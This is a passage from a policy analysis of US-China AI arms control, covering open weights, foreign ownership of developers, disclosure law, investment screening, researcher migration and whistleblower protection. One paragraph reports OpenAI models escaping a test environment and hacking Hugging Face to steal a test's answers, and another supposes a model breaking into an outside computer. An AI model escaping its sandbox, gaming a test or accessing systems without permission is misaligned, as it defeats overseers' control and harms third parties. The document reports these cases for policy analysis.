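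Supporters of strict controls would object that computing power is a real advantage and that a customer could break its promise. Renting out computing power reduces this problem, because the US government can have a rental stopped if the customer breaks its word, whereas it can't take back the H200 chips it has cleared for sale to China. Strict controls also make compliance harder to check. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, and foreign cloud companies will not see anything it trains on Huawei chips inside China.

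But Chinese factories can't make enough chips to replace what these companies are losing, so the rule probably reduces the total computing power they have for now. Washington has to choose between slowing Chinese developers and being able to see some of what they do. It should keep the rule strict if it mainly wants a lead, but conditional licences are a better use of its leverage if it wants an agreement it can check. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng.

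### Weights that nobody can recall

None of these controls works on an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published so that others can run and alter it. Once thousands of people have downloaded the files, no government can get them back, whether it bases its controls on territory, nationality or technology.

A government can have little time to get a model withdrawn before its weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, the Chinese government could in principle have ordered Moonshot to withdraw the model, much as the US government's order took Fable 5 offline. After 4 November, such an order would have closed Moonshot's own service but left every downloaded copy working. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

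Safeguards have to come before publication too. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Removing dangerous material from the training data lasts longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this for biological weapons and found that small models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks, and The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The filtered model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which got 33 per cent. Filtering seems to work less well for hacking than for biology, probably because a model that is good at programming can work out much of the missing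 material.

An agreement should therefore treat publishing weights as a separate step from launching a service. The two governments could require a short test before a developer offers a model online, where the developer can still withdraw it, and the full 45 days before the developer publishes the weights. If the longer period had run from 23 October, Moonshot could not have published K3.1 Pro before 7 December. Neither government should promise to keep a dangerous model out of circulation once its weights are public, because no government could meet such an obligation of result.

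Many countries would oppose any limit on open weights, even a short delay. A European or Malaysian company that runs Kimi on its own servers doesn't have to worry about a letter from the American commerce secretary. The same feature that makes published models so hard to control protects these users from Washington and Beijing, and they have had more reason to want that protection since June 2026.

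## Accounting for foreign investors and parent companies

Some AI developers have foreign investors or parent companies. SoftBank of Japan owns about 13 per cent of OpenAI, and London-based Google DeepMind belongs entirely to an American company. Foreign shareholders do not change a company's nationality. In 1970 the International Court of Justice rejected a claim that Belgium had brought against Spain on behalf of the Belgian owners of a power company, because the company was registered in Canada. On that reasoning, SoftBank's stake does not make OpenAI partly Japanese or make Japan responsible for what OpenAI does. Negotiators still need to know whether an investor could make it harder for a company to keep a promise, or make a government less willing to give one.

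### Who owns the developers

Investment announcements usually include the amount invested but much less detail about what the investor gets in return. A shareholder may get votes, the right to name a director or a veto over certain decisions, or may get only a share of the profits.

SoftBank's investment in OpenAI is probably the largest foreign investment in an American developer. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced in February that it would invest another $30 billion, for a total of $64.6 billion. SoftBank paid the last $10 billion on 1 October, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

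MGX, a technology fund backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in several rival AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI, according to Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026). Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) puts the fund's gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion, which suggests it owns at least 1 per cent of the company. Singapore's state fund GIC is one of Anthropic's largest investors, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic more than once, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

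| Developer | Foreign owner | Holding | Control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | SoftBank, Japan | About 13 per cent | OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors | SoftBank; OpenAI's 2025 restructuring |
| OpenAI and xAI (US) | MGX, Abu Dhabi | Invests from a fund of nearly $50 billion | OpenAI as above; Elon Musk controls xAI | Dina |
| Anthropic (US) | GIC, Singapore; Qatar Investment Authority; MGX | MGX at least 1 per cent; GIC among the largest investors | No right to name a director | CNA; Zawya; Varghese |
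| Google DeepMind (UK) | Alphabet, US | 100 per cent | Complete | Google's purchase in 2014 |
| Tencent (China) | Prosus, Netherlands | About 23 per cent in 2025 | Ordinary votes and two directors | Prosus's accounts |
| ByteDance (China) | Investment firms, many of them American | About 60 per cent | Some board seats, but the founder reportedly has most of the votes | ByteDance's public statements |

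Foreign investors have less control over the Chinese companies than these percentages would normally give them. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet services, so foreign investors usually buy shares in a Cayman Islands company. That company doesn't own the Chinese firm that holds the licences, but has contracts with it. If Beijing ordered the Chinese firm to hold back a model, the Cayman shareholders could do little about it.

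DeepMind is the opposite case, because its foreign owner has full control. Its founders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. Parliament could require DeepMind to report training runs that it manages from London. But Google decides when to release Gemini, and a British promise to delay it by 45 days would work only in Britain. An American order like the one against Fable 5 could also bar DeepMind's British researchers from using a model they helped build. Britain would therefore need an understanding with Washington before promising much about its best-known AI laboratory. Nor can Britain use its investment law to undo Google's purchase, because the law covers only deals completed since November 2020.

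### What 980 million Anthropic shares would buy

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026. A foreign state that bought them all would have paid about $81.3 billion, the total reported in AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), and would own roughly 7 per cent of the company. This percentage is based on Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), which reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6 per cent of the company. That implies about 13.3 billion shares in total.

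A foreign investor in Anthropic could not choose a single director. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and they appoint their own successors. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a special share with 50.1 per cent of that vote.

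A state that bought every ordinary share would have only 49.9 per cent of the vote, so the founders could still outvote it. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google have even less voting power, because their combined 28 per cent consists entirely of non-voting shares.

Anthropic's investors had slightly more formal power when the company was smaller. Before its listing, preferred shareholders elected one of the seven directors, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

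The founders could still lose control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that their special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow the split among ordinary shares. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, so a holder of 980 million could have considerable influence in such a dispute, but only over three of the seven seats.

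The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outside investors have no part in that decision either.

A large shareholder could also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets anyone with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance the two. An investor who sued because Anthropic had accepted a safety delay would probably lose, since the company's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI.

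Investors get more influence over Anthropic from its need for money than from the courts. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale, but has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. Anthropic will have to earn or raise the difference, and whoever provides new money can ask for conditions.

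Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a 45-day delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding it was counting on, without any shareholder vote. Google is American, but a foreign fund could ask for the same clause. Zinner points out that the existence of such rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

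### Pressure from investors

OpenAI's investors influenced who ran the company in November 2023 without having a vote. When the non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft, which had no board seat, offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Almost all of them threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff probably mattered more than the money, but Microsoft's offer made their threat credible.

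An investor that dislikes an AI agreement could lobby its own government. SoftBank has a strong motive to do this in Tokyo. Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, reports that SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion, borrowed $10 billion on terms linked to that stake, and pledged billions more for data centres that OpenAI is likely to use. A strict limit on new models could hurt all three. There is no clear public case of an investor persuading its government to oppose an AI safety limit, but such conversations are usually private, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened.

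MGX has little need to lobby because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. When he visited Washington in March 2025, the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later, the Trump administration agreed to a plan for selling the country large numbers of advanced chips. This is good evidence that an investing state can win changes in American AI policy, although the Emirates wanted more chips and weren't trying to block a limit on models.

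Investors can also threaten to withhold funding. SoftBank's 2025 deal with OpenAI let SoftBank cut its planned funding by billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October. So investors have used conditional funding to change how a frontier developer governs itself, but there is no comparable public evidence of an investor making such a threat over an arms control promise. The threat weakens once the investor has paid. SoftBank could have used its instalments as leverage until 1 October, but now it would have to apply pressure by selling shares or refusing to join the next funding round.

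In a memo to Anthropic's staff that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that he wanted money from Gulf funds without agreeing to build large data centres in the region. He worried that the prospect of future investment would give the funds "soft power" over the company.

Governments have openly tied investment to data centre sites. Under the May 2025 plan, the Emirates promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large as the ones it would host. The Emirati state-owned company MGX invests in OpenAI, which is to run a site in Abu Dhabi. This doesn't prove that the investment was made in exchange for the site. But if Washington agreed with Beijing to limit AI training there, the Emirates would have reason to object both as a host and as an investor.

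The US government has used the same method. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

Finally, an investor could claim compensation under an investment treaty, which lets a foreign company take a government to arbitration for treating its investment unfairly. No claim over a limit on frontier AI is publicly known. The nearest case is probably Huawei's claim against Sweden, brought in 2022 after Sweden excluded the company from 5G networks. Tribunals have often accepted general rules that protect the public. In 2016, for example, Philip Morris lost its case against Uruguay over health warnings on cigarette packets. A testing rule that applied equally to every developer should therefore be fairly safe from such claims, but a rule aimed at a single foreign-owned company would be riskier.

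The United States has no treaty of this kind with Japan, the Emirates or Qatar, although its trade agreement with Singapore allows such claims. SoftBank, MGX and the Qatari fund would therefore have to bring a claim through a subsidiary in another country, and a tribunal might reject the claim if the investor had moved its shares there just to sue.

### Secret talks and listed companies

Negotiators like secrecy because it lets them try out a concession without defending it in public. A publicly traded company has duties to its shareholders that can conflict with that secrecy.

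US law requires a listed company to report some events within four business days and to describe in its quarterly reports any known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect its results. The company doesn't have to announce every important fact immediately, but it must not mislead investors by telling only half the truth. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had repeatedly denied being in merger talks while they were under way. The Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

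Suppose the Treasury tells Anthropic in confidence that there is a one-in-three chance of a 45-day testing rule. The rule would delay a model that Anthropic expects to earn $6 billion in those 45 days. One-third of that is $2 billion, or about 12 per cent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's third quarter. Investors would want to know. Anthropic could probably stay silent until its next quarterly report, but its executives couldn't trade on the news. The company also couldn't tell the public that it expected no delay, though it could decline to comment.

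The US government can keep the draft secret for longer by classifying it. Securities and Exchange Commission rules require companies to leave information out of their filings if the government has classified it to protect national defence or foreign policy. But the company can then discuss the draft only with people who have security clearances, and the engineers whose advice the negotiators need may not have them.

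Classifying a limit won't hide it for long once it takes effect, because customers will notice that a model is late. Governments shouldn't plan on secret limits for commercial products. Disclosure also benefits the other side. If Anthropic told its shareholders that an agreement had delayed a model, Beijing would have reason to believe it, because the company could be punished for making a false statement.

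A listed company must report a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors, though the US attorney general can delay this for 30 days or more to protect national security. Washington might therefore use the incident channel to tell Chinese officials about a theft of Anthropic's model weights before the company's shareholders learn of it. The agreement should forbid officials on both sides from trading on such warnings.

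Some Chinese developers have similar duties. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they must by law disclose inside information as soon as reasonably practicable, unless it concerns unfinished negotiations that remain confidential. A listed investor can also disclose information about a private developer, as SoftBank did when it reported the dates and size of its payments to OpenAI in its results.

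### Screening money in both directions

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases for security risks, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell. The treasury secretary chairs CFIUS, so Scott Bessent is responsible for both the AI dialogue and the review of foreign investment.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in sensitive businesses, but only if the investor gets a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. A fund that accepts none of these can usually avoid review, which gives foreign states one reason to take non-voting shares. The law deals sensibly with spying and direct control, but it is less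 suited to investors who set revenue targets or hope for a local data centre.

Developers also screen some investors themselves. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its non-voting shares in Anthropic in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on security grounds. A company linked to an Abu Dhabi state fund bought the largest portion.

The United States also restricts outbound investment. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has banned Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models using more than 10^25 operations, with lower thresholds for some uses. Congress strengthened the legal basis for these restrictions that December. The main exception is for publicly traded shares, so an American pension fund can still buy shares in Tencent.

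The US rule on outbound investment uses a compute threshold that would also be a sensible starting point for reporting training runs. American investors must make a reasonable effort to find out whether a Chinese company has passed it. Their inquiries could have produced useful information about Chinese training, but in practice the ban gives investors a reason to avoid these companies, and a company that doesn't want American money has no reason to answer.

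### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

China used its own screening powers in 2026 to block a deal between Meta and the company behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research on a user's behalf. The company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in 2025. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) presents the move as a way around American limits on investing in Chinese AI.

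Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Chinese officials began investigating almost at once, although Meta insisted that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". By early May, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had cited national security and ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

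Meta complied in stages. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus gave some users until 23 August to save data they had created since the takeover, before deleting it. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the separation a "rare unwinding" of an international technology deal.

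By September, after Meta's purchase had failed, the founders were running Manus again, but its future ownership was unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make Tencent, a Chinese company, the largest shareholder, even though Manus had left China.

Beijing prevailed even though the buyer was American and the company was in Singapore. The founders' ties to China probably helped, as did the roughly $18 billion Meta earned from customers in China in 2024, mostly advertisers. The United States and China have no investment treaty under which Meta could have sought compensation.

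American negotiators can reasonably expect Beijing to claim authority over Chinese-founded developers that move abroad. That could be useful in an agreement, since a company couldn't escape a Chinese reporting duty just by re-registering in Singapore. But Manus makes agents and isn't a leading trainer of frontier models, so the case is weak evidence of how well Beijing could supervise a training run overseas. Reversing Meta's purchase of Manus also can't erase what Meta's engineers learned from working with the company's technology for months.

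### Whether shared investors calm the race

Investors who own parts of several rivals might ease competition between them. MGX gains little if OpenAI takes a customer from Anthropic, because it owns shares in both. It should also mind a shared 45-day testing rule less than a company that fears falling behind. A 2018 paper by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found evidence of a similar effect among airlines. It estimated that shared shareholders had raised American ticket prices by 3 to 7 per cent, presumably because the airlines competed less fiercely. Other economists have disputed the result.

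Critics see divided loyalties instead. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) asks how a company that wants to keep AI away from repressive governments can have Abu Dhabi as a part-owner. An investor in several developers might also pass one company's plans to another. OpenAI evidently worried about this in 2024, when it reportedly asked new investors not to fund certain competitors.

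History gives limited support to the hope that shared ownership between rival countries helps prevent war. From 1886, the Nobel-Dynamite Trust, a London company with British and German shareholders, owned explosives makers in both countries. The explosives makers shared profits for almost thirty years, which gave the shareholders good reason to want peace. But the shareholders didn't decide whether their governments went to war, and the arrangement didn't prevent the First World War. The owners broke up the trust in 1915.

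The same is true of AI investors, few of whom now own shares in both American and Chinese developers. The outward investment ban and the Manus order both discourage it. Abu Dhabi is one of the exceptions, because another of its state funds bought shares in MiniMax's Hong Kong listing. Its holdings on either side are probably too small to slow the race, and they carry too few votes for it to dictate what a developer does.

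The fear of divided loyalties is slightly better founded, because investors have already used conditional funding to get what they wanted. Before promising a 45-day delay, American officials should ask each developer which of its funding agreements the delay would breach, since they could not learn this from a list of shareholders.

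## Accounting for staff who cross borders

Many of the people who build American AI models grew up in China, and some of the people who build Chinese models got their training in the United States. Both governments have begun to restrict what these people may see or where they may travel. These restrictions affect who can sit on a delegation and sometimes who can do the safety work it promises.

### Where leading researchers come from

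The best public evidence comes from NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting and traced the education of almost 4,000 authors, using first degrees as a rough guide to where they began. About half took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, while the share who took it in the United States fell from 20 to 12 per cent. About 37 per cent of the authors now work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. Of those at American institutions, roughly 35 per cent took their first degree in China, about as many as took it in the United States.

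Frontier developers publish little, so conference papers are an imperfect guide to their staff. The Economist also traced 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had a degree from a Chinese university. The list includes marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

Most Chinese researchers who reach the United States seem to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, began with 675 authors from the 2019 conference, 100 of whom had first degrees from China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Yang Zhilin, one of those who returned, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then founded Moonshot.

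The Hoover Institution (2026) studied all 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 145 had never held a post outside China. Another 80 had previously had an American affiliation, and most of those are now in China. This result looks like the opposite of Carnegie's because Hoover started with people who had worked on DeepSeek's models, so it was bound to find many who had returned to China. Sheehan and Zhuang give the better estimate of how many people leave.

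Fewer Chinese-trained AI researchers are arriving in America. About a third of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees had remained in China in 2019, compared with 68 per cent in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that America's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, on a 12-month rolling average. Its data cover only talent outside China, so they are a poor guide to movement between the two countries.

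An American negotiator looking for someone who understands a particular safety test may find that the best candidate is a Chinese citizen. Foreigners generally can't get US security clearances, and a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may wait a long time for one. On the Chinese side, younger experts have increasingly trained at home, so fewer of them will know from experience how an American laboratory works. Neither team can use figures on researchers' first degrees to work out how many people a nationality rule would exclude, because a first degree from Tsinghua doesn't show a person's current citizenship.

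### Deemed exports and the June order

US export law can treat a conversation in a San Francisco office as an export to China. Under the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Showing the person the code or explaining it aloud counts as a release. The export is deemed to go to the person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a researcher born in Beijing who later became Canadian counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to naturalised Americans or US permanent residents, according to the bureau's guidance page, *Deemed exports*.

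Licence requirements usually depend heavily on which country a person is from. A company might need a licence to show a chip design to an Iranian engineer but not to a British one. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic did not distinguish between countries, even for the company's own employees.

The legal theory was weak for customers, who see only a model's answers, but somewhat stronger for Anthropic's engineers, some of whom work directly with the source code and weights. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading, foreign employees who only maintain AI infrastructure could also need licences. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added contractors, even those who reach a model only through an internal tool that automatically forwards their requests.

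Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again after 14 days. The letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted them in a single clause but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place for another four days. Anthropic needed a better filter to get its models back, and the order probably barred some of the people best able to build and test one. The number of employees affected isn't public, so it is hard to know how much this slowed the work. The order also shut out the British staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable's safeguards with Anthropic before launch.

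A similar order could make the US government break a promise. Suppose Washington has promised to warn Beijing of serious incidents, so American developers must report them to Washington within 24 hours, and the engineer who reads one company's logs is British. If an export order arrives on Friday and the company's model breaks into an outside computer on Saturday, the engineer cannot legally look at what it did. The company then reports the incident late, and Washington warns Beijing late.

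Commerce could avoid this by issuing named safety and incident staff standing licences that would remain valid whatever it later ordered about customers. Licences could also matter in the talks, because the rules cover spoken exchanges abroad. An American company's engineer might need one to explain a controlled testing method to Chinese officials in Geneva. Published research is exempt, which is a good reason to start joint work with published tests.

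### China's restrictions on travel

China has tightened its own controls in stages, starting in early 2025 with advice to AI executives to avoid the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* attributes the advice to fears that travellers might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them as leverage in negotiations. The second fear has some basis. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at Washington's request in December 2018, and Trump said days later that he might intervene in the case if it helped a trade deal.

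On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China now required people doing strategically important AI work to get approval before any trip abroad. The rule covers founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2026). Beijing has not published the criteria, but according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, officials choose people for their importance to China's AI plans rather than their rank. Outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July also restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

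Nobody seems to have counted the trips these rules prevented, so their effect on Track 2 dialogue has to be inferred. China's big developers were absent from the Geneva meetings of 2023, well before the restrictions, so lifting the restrictions would not necessarily bring those companies to such meetings. The approval rule probably makes Chinese participants less candid, since they know that officials allowed them to come and may question them afterwards. It also makes their attendance more informative, because if a DeepSeek engineer turns up in Geneva, someone in Beijing presumably wanted the conversation to happen.

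Organisers can meet in China instead, but Americans worry about being stopped from leaving. In July 2025 the bank Wells Fargo suspended travel to China after the authorities there barred one of its bankers from leaving. The two governments could address both sides' fears by promising in writing not to detain named participants or block their return. They would give up very little by doing so, and companies would not need to do anything.

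### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that increasingly designs its own successors. They argued that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone (Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the passage).

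A copy of the signatory list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. Senior figures signed as well as junior staff, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The text they signed did not call for a halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that the signatories he knew wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it.

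The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and paused some training. Fortune (2026) attributes the pauses partly to employees' concerns, whereas the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) connects them to the hacking incidents and notes that the companies largely resumed training after strengthening their safeguards.

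Politicians had mixed reactions to the letter. In early September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the laboratories to coordinate on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On 8 September Bessent, who was about to lead the talks with China, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The September dialogue produced an incident channel but no public commitment on pacing. The employees' letter thus seems to have influenced their employers more than the government it addressed.

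It still helps an American negotiator. In Putnam's terms, it suggests the American win-set is wider than company lobbyists might claim, because a developer can't easily argue that its engineers would never accept a 45-day test. But supporting tools for slowing down is much easier than accepting a particular delay to one's own model. Employees can also narrow the win-set. Earlier in 2026, hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed a letter opposing the Pentagon's demands for fewer limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

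Staff can also leave. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, moved from Anthropic to Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's leaders had called China a security threat. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) quotes a post in which Yao wrote, "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements." Chinese developers' staff have published no comparable letter, so American officials know much less about what Chinese engineers would support than Chinese officials can learn about American engineers from the news.

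### Staff who report problems

If a developer hides a training run, some of its employees will know. Whether they tell anyone depends partly on their legal protection, and most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that this was not enough for AI, where dangerous work may be legal (The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). That spring, OpenAI had dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company.

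California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who handle safety risks at a frontier developer if they report a catastrophic danger, even if the danger breaks no law. But it covers only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal whistleblower bill for AI workers in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law.

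| Whom the employee tells | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer | California protects safety staff at frontier developers | Protected for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | No general protection |
| The home government | California's law covers state and federal officials | Protected on the same terms | Official guidance promises rewards and protection, but officials have wide discretion |
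| An outside evaluator or the press | Little protection | Protected mainly if officials fail to act or danger is imminent | Risky |
| The other government in an agreement | No protection; may be a crime | No protection under the whistleblower law | May be a crime under secrecy or espionage law |

The Chinese guidance dates from 2019 and covers "major risks" as well as violations. A few months later, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An engineer at a Chinese developer probably remembers that case better than the guidance.

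The bottom row matters most for arms control. An American engineer who told Chinese officials about a hidden run could face prosecution for stealing trade secrets, even if the run broke a promise to China. Governments are unlikely to change that, but they can make it a crime under their own laws for a company to file a false report under the agreement. An employee who told American officials about a false report would then be disclosing an ordinary violation of American law, which existing protections handle better.

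A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain the position of staff can be when they talk to outside evaluators. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which tests models for developers, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, according to the Associated Press.

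Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Companies need rules about confidential information, but evaluators also need frank answers. If an agreement relies on outside testers, the implementing law should list what staff may tell them without asking a manager first, because careful employees will otherwise say as little as possible.

### Moving between companies and government

Governments need people who have worked at AI developers, because they know which promises are feasible and which engineer to call when something goes wrong. Paul Christiano, who once led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American side at the Geneva talks that year, later joined Anthropic to run its national security policy.

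Money is the first difficulty for anyone joining the government. Federal pay for most specialists stops at around $200,000 a year, far below what a leading developer offers. US law also makes it a crime for officials to work on a particular matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse or a company with which they are discussing a job. An engineer with $5 million of OpenAI shares who was asked to help draft a 45-day testing rule aimed at a handful of developers would have to sell the shares, stay out of the matter or get a waiver. The government can let officials who must sell defer the tax, but shares in a private company may be hard to sell quickly. A waiver is easier but looks worse. The White House granted one to its AI adviser David Sacks in 2025, while he was still disposing of investments in AI companies.

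The rules for departing officials have a gap that negotiators should close. For one year, a former official may not use confidential information from a continuing trade or treaty negotiation to advise anyone else about it. But the statute defines a treaty as an agreement that needs the Senate's consent, and ties trade negotiations to a 1988 trade law. The US-China AI dialogue probably meets neither definition. Officials could therefore leave the delegation in December and advise a developer about the next round in January, as long as they kept classified information secret and obeyed the general limits on lobbying former colleagues. Washington could require every delegate to sign a one-year restriction before joining.

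China bars former civil servants from working for companies directly related to their old duties, for three years if they were senior and two otherwise. But many of its AI experts work for institutes rather than ministries, so the rule may not cover some of the people who attend the talks.

### Spies and screening by nationality

Chinese spying on American AI companies is a real problem. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on their relatives in China. A developer should consider this risk when it decides who may copy its weights.

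Nationality is still a crude way to find spies. If two of a company's 1,000 foreign employees are spies, a ban on foreign staff removes 998 honest people to stop them, and does nothing about an American who sells secrets for money. In the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, was a German-born British citizen, but Theodore Hall, who passed on some of the same secrets, was an American from New York.

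Screening also puts off people the United States wants to keep. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates at American universities, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) describes a study which found that immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of 42 leading American AI start-ups. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China.

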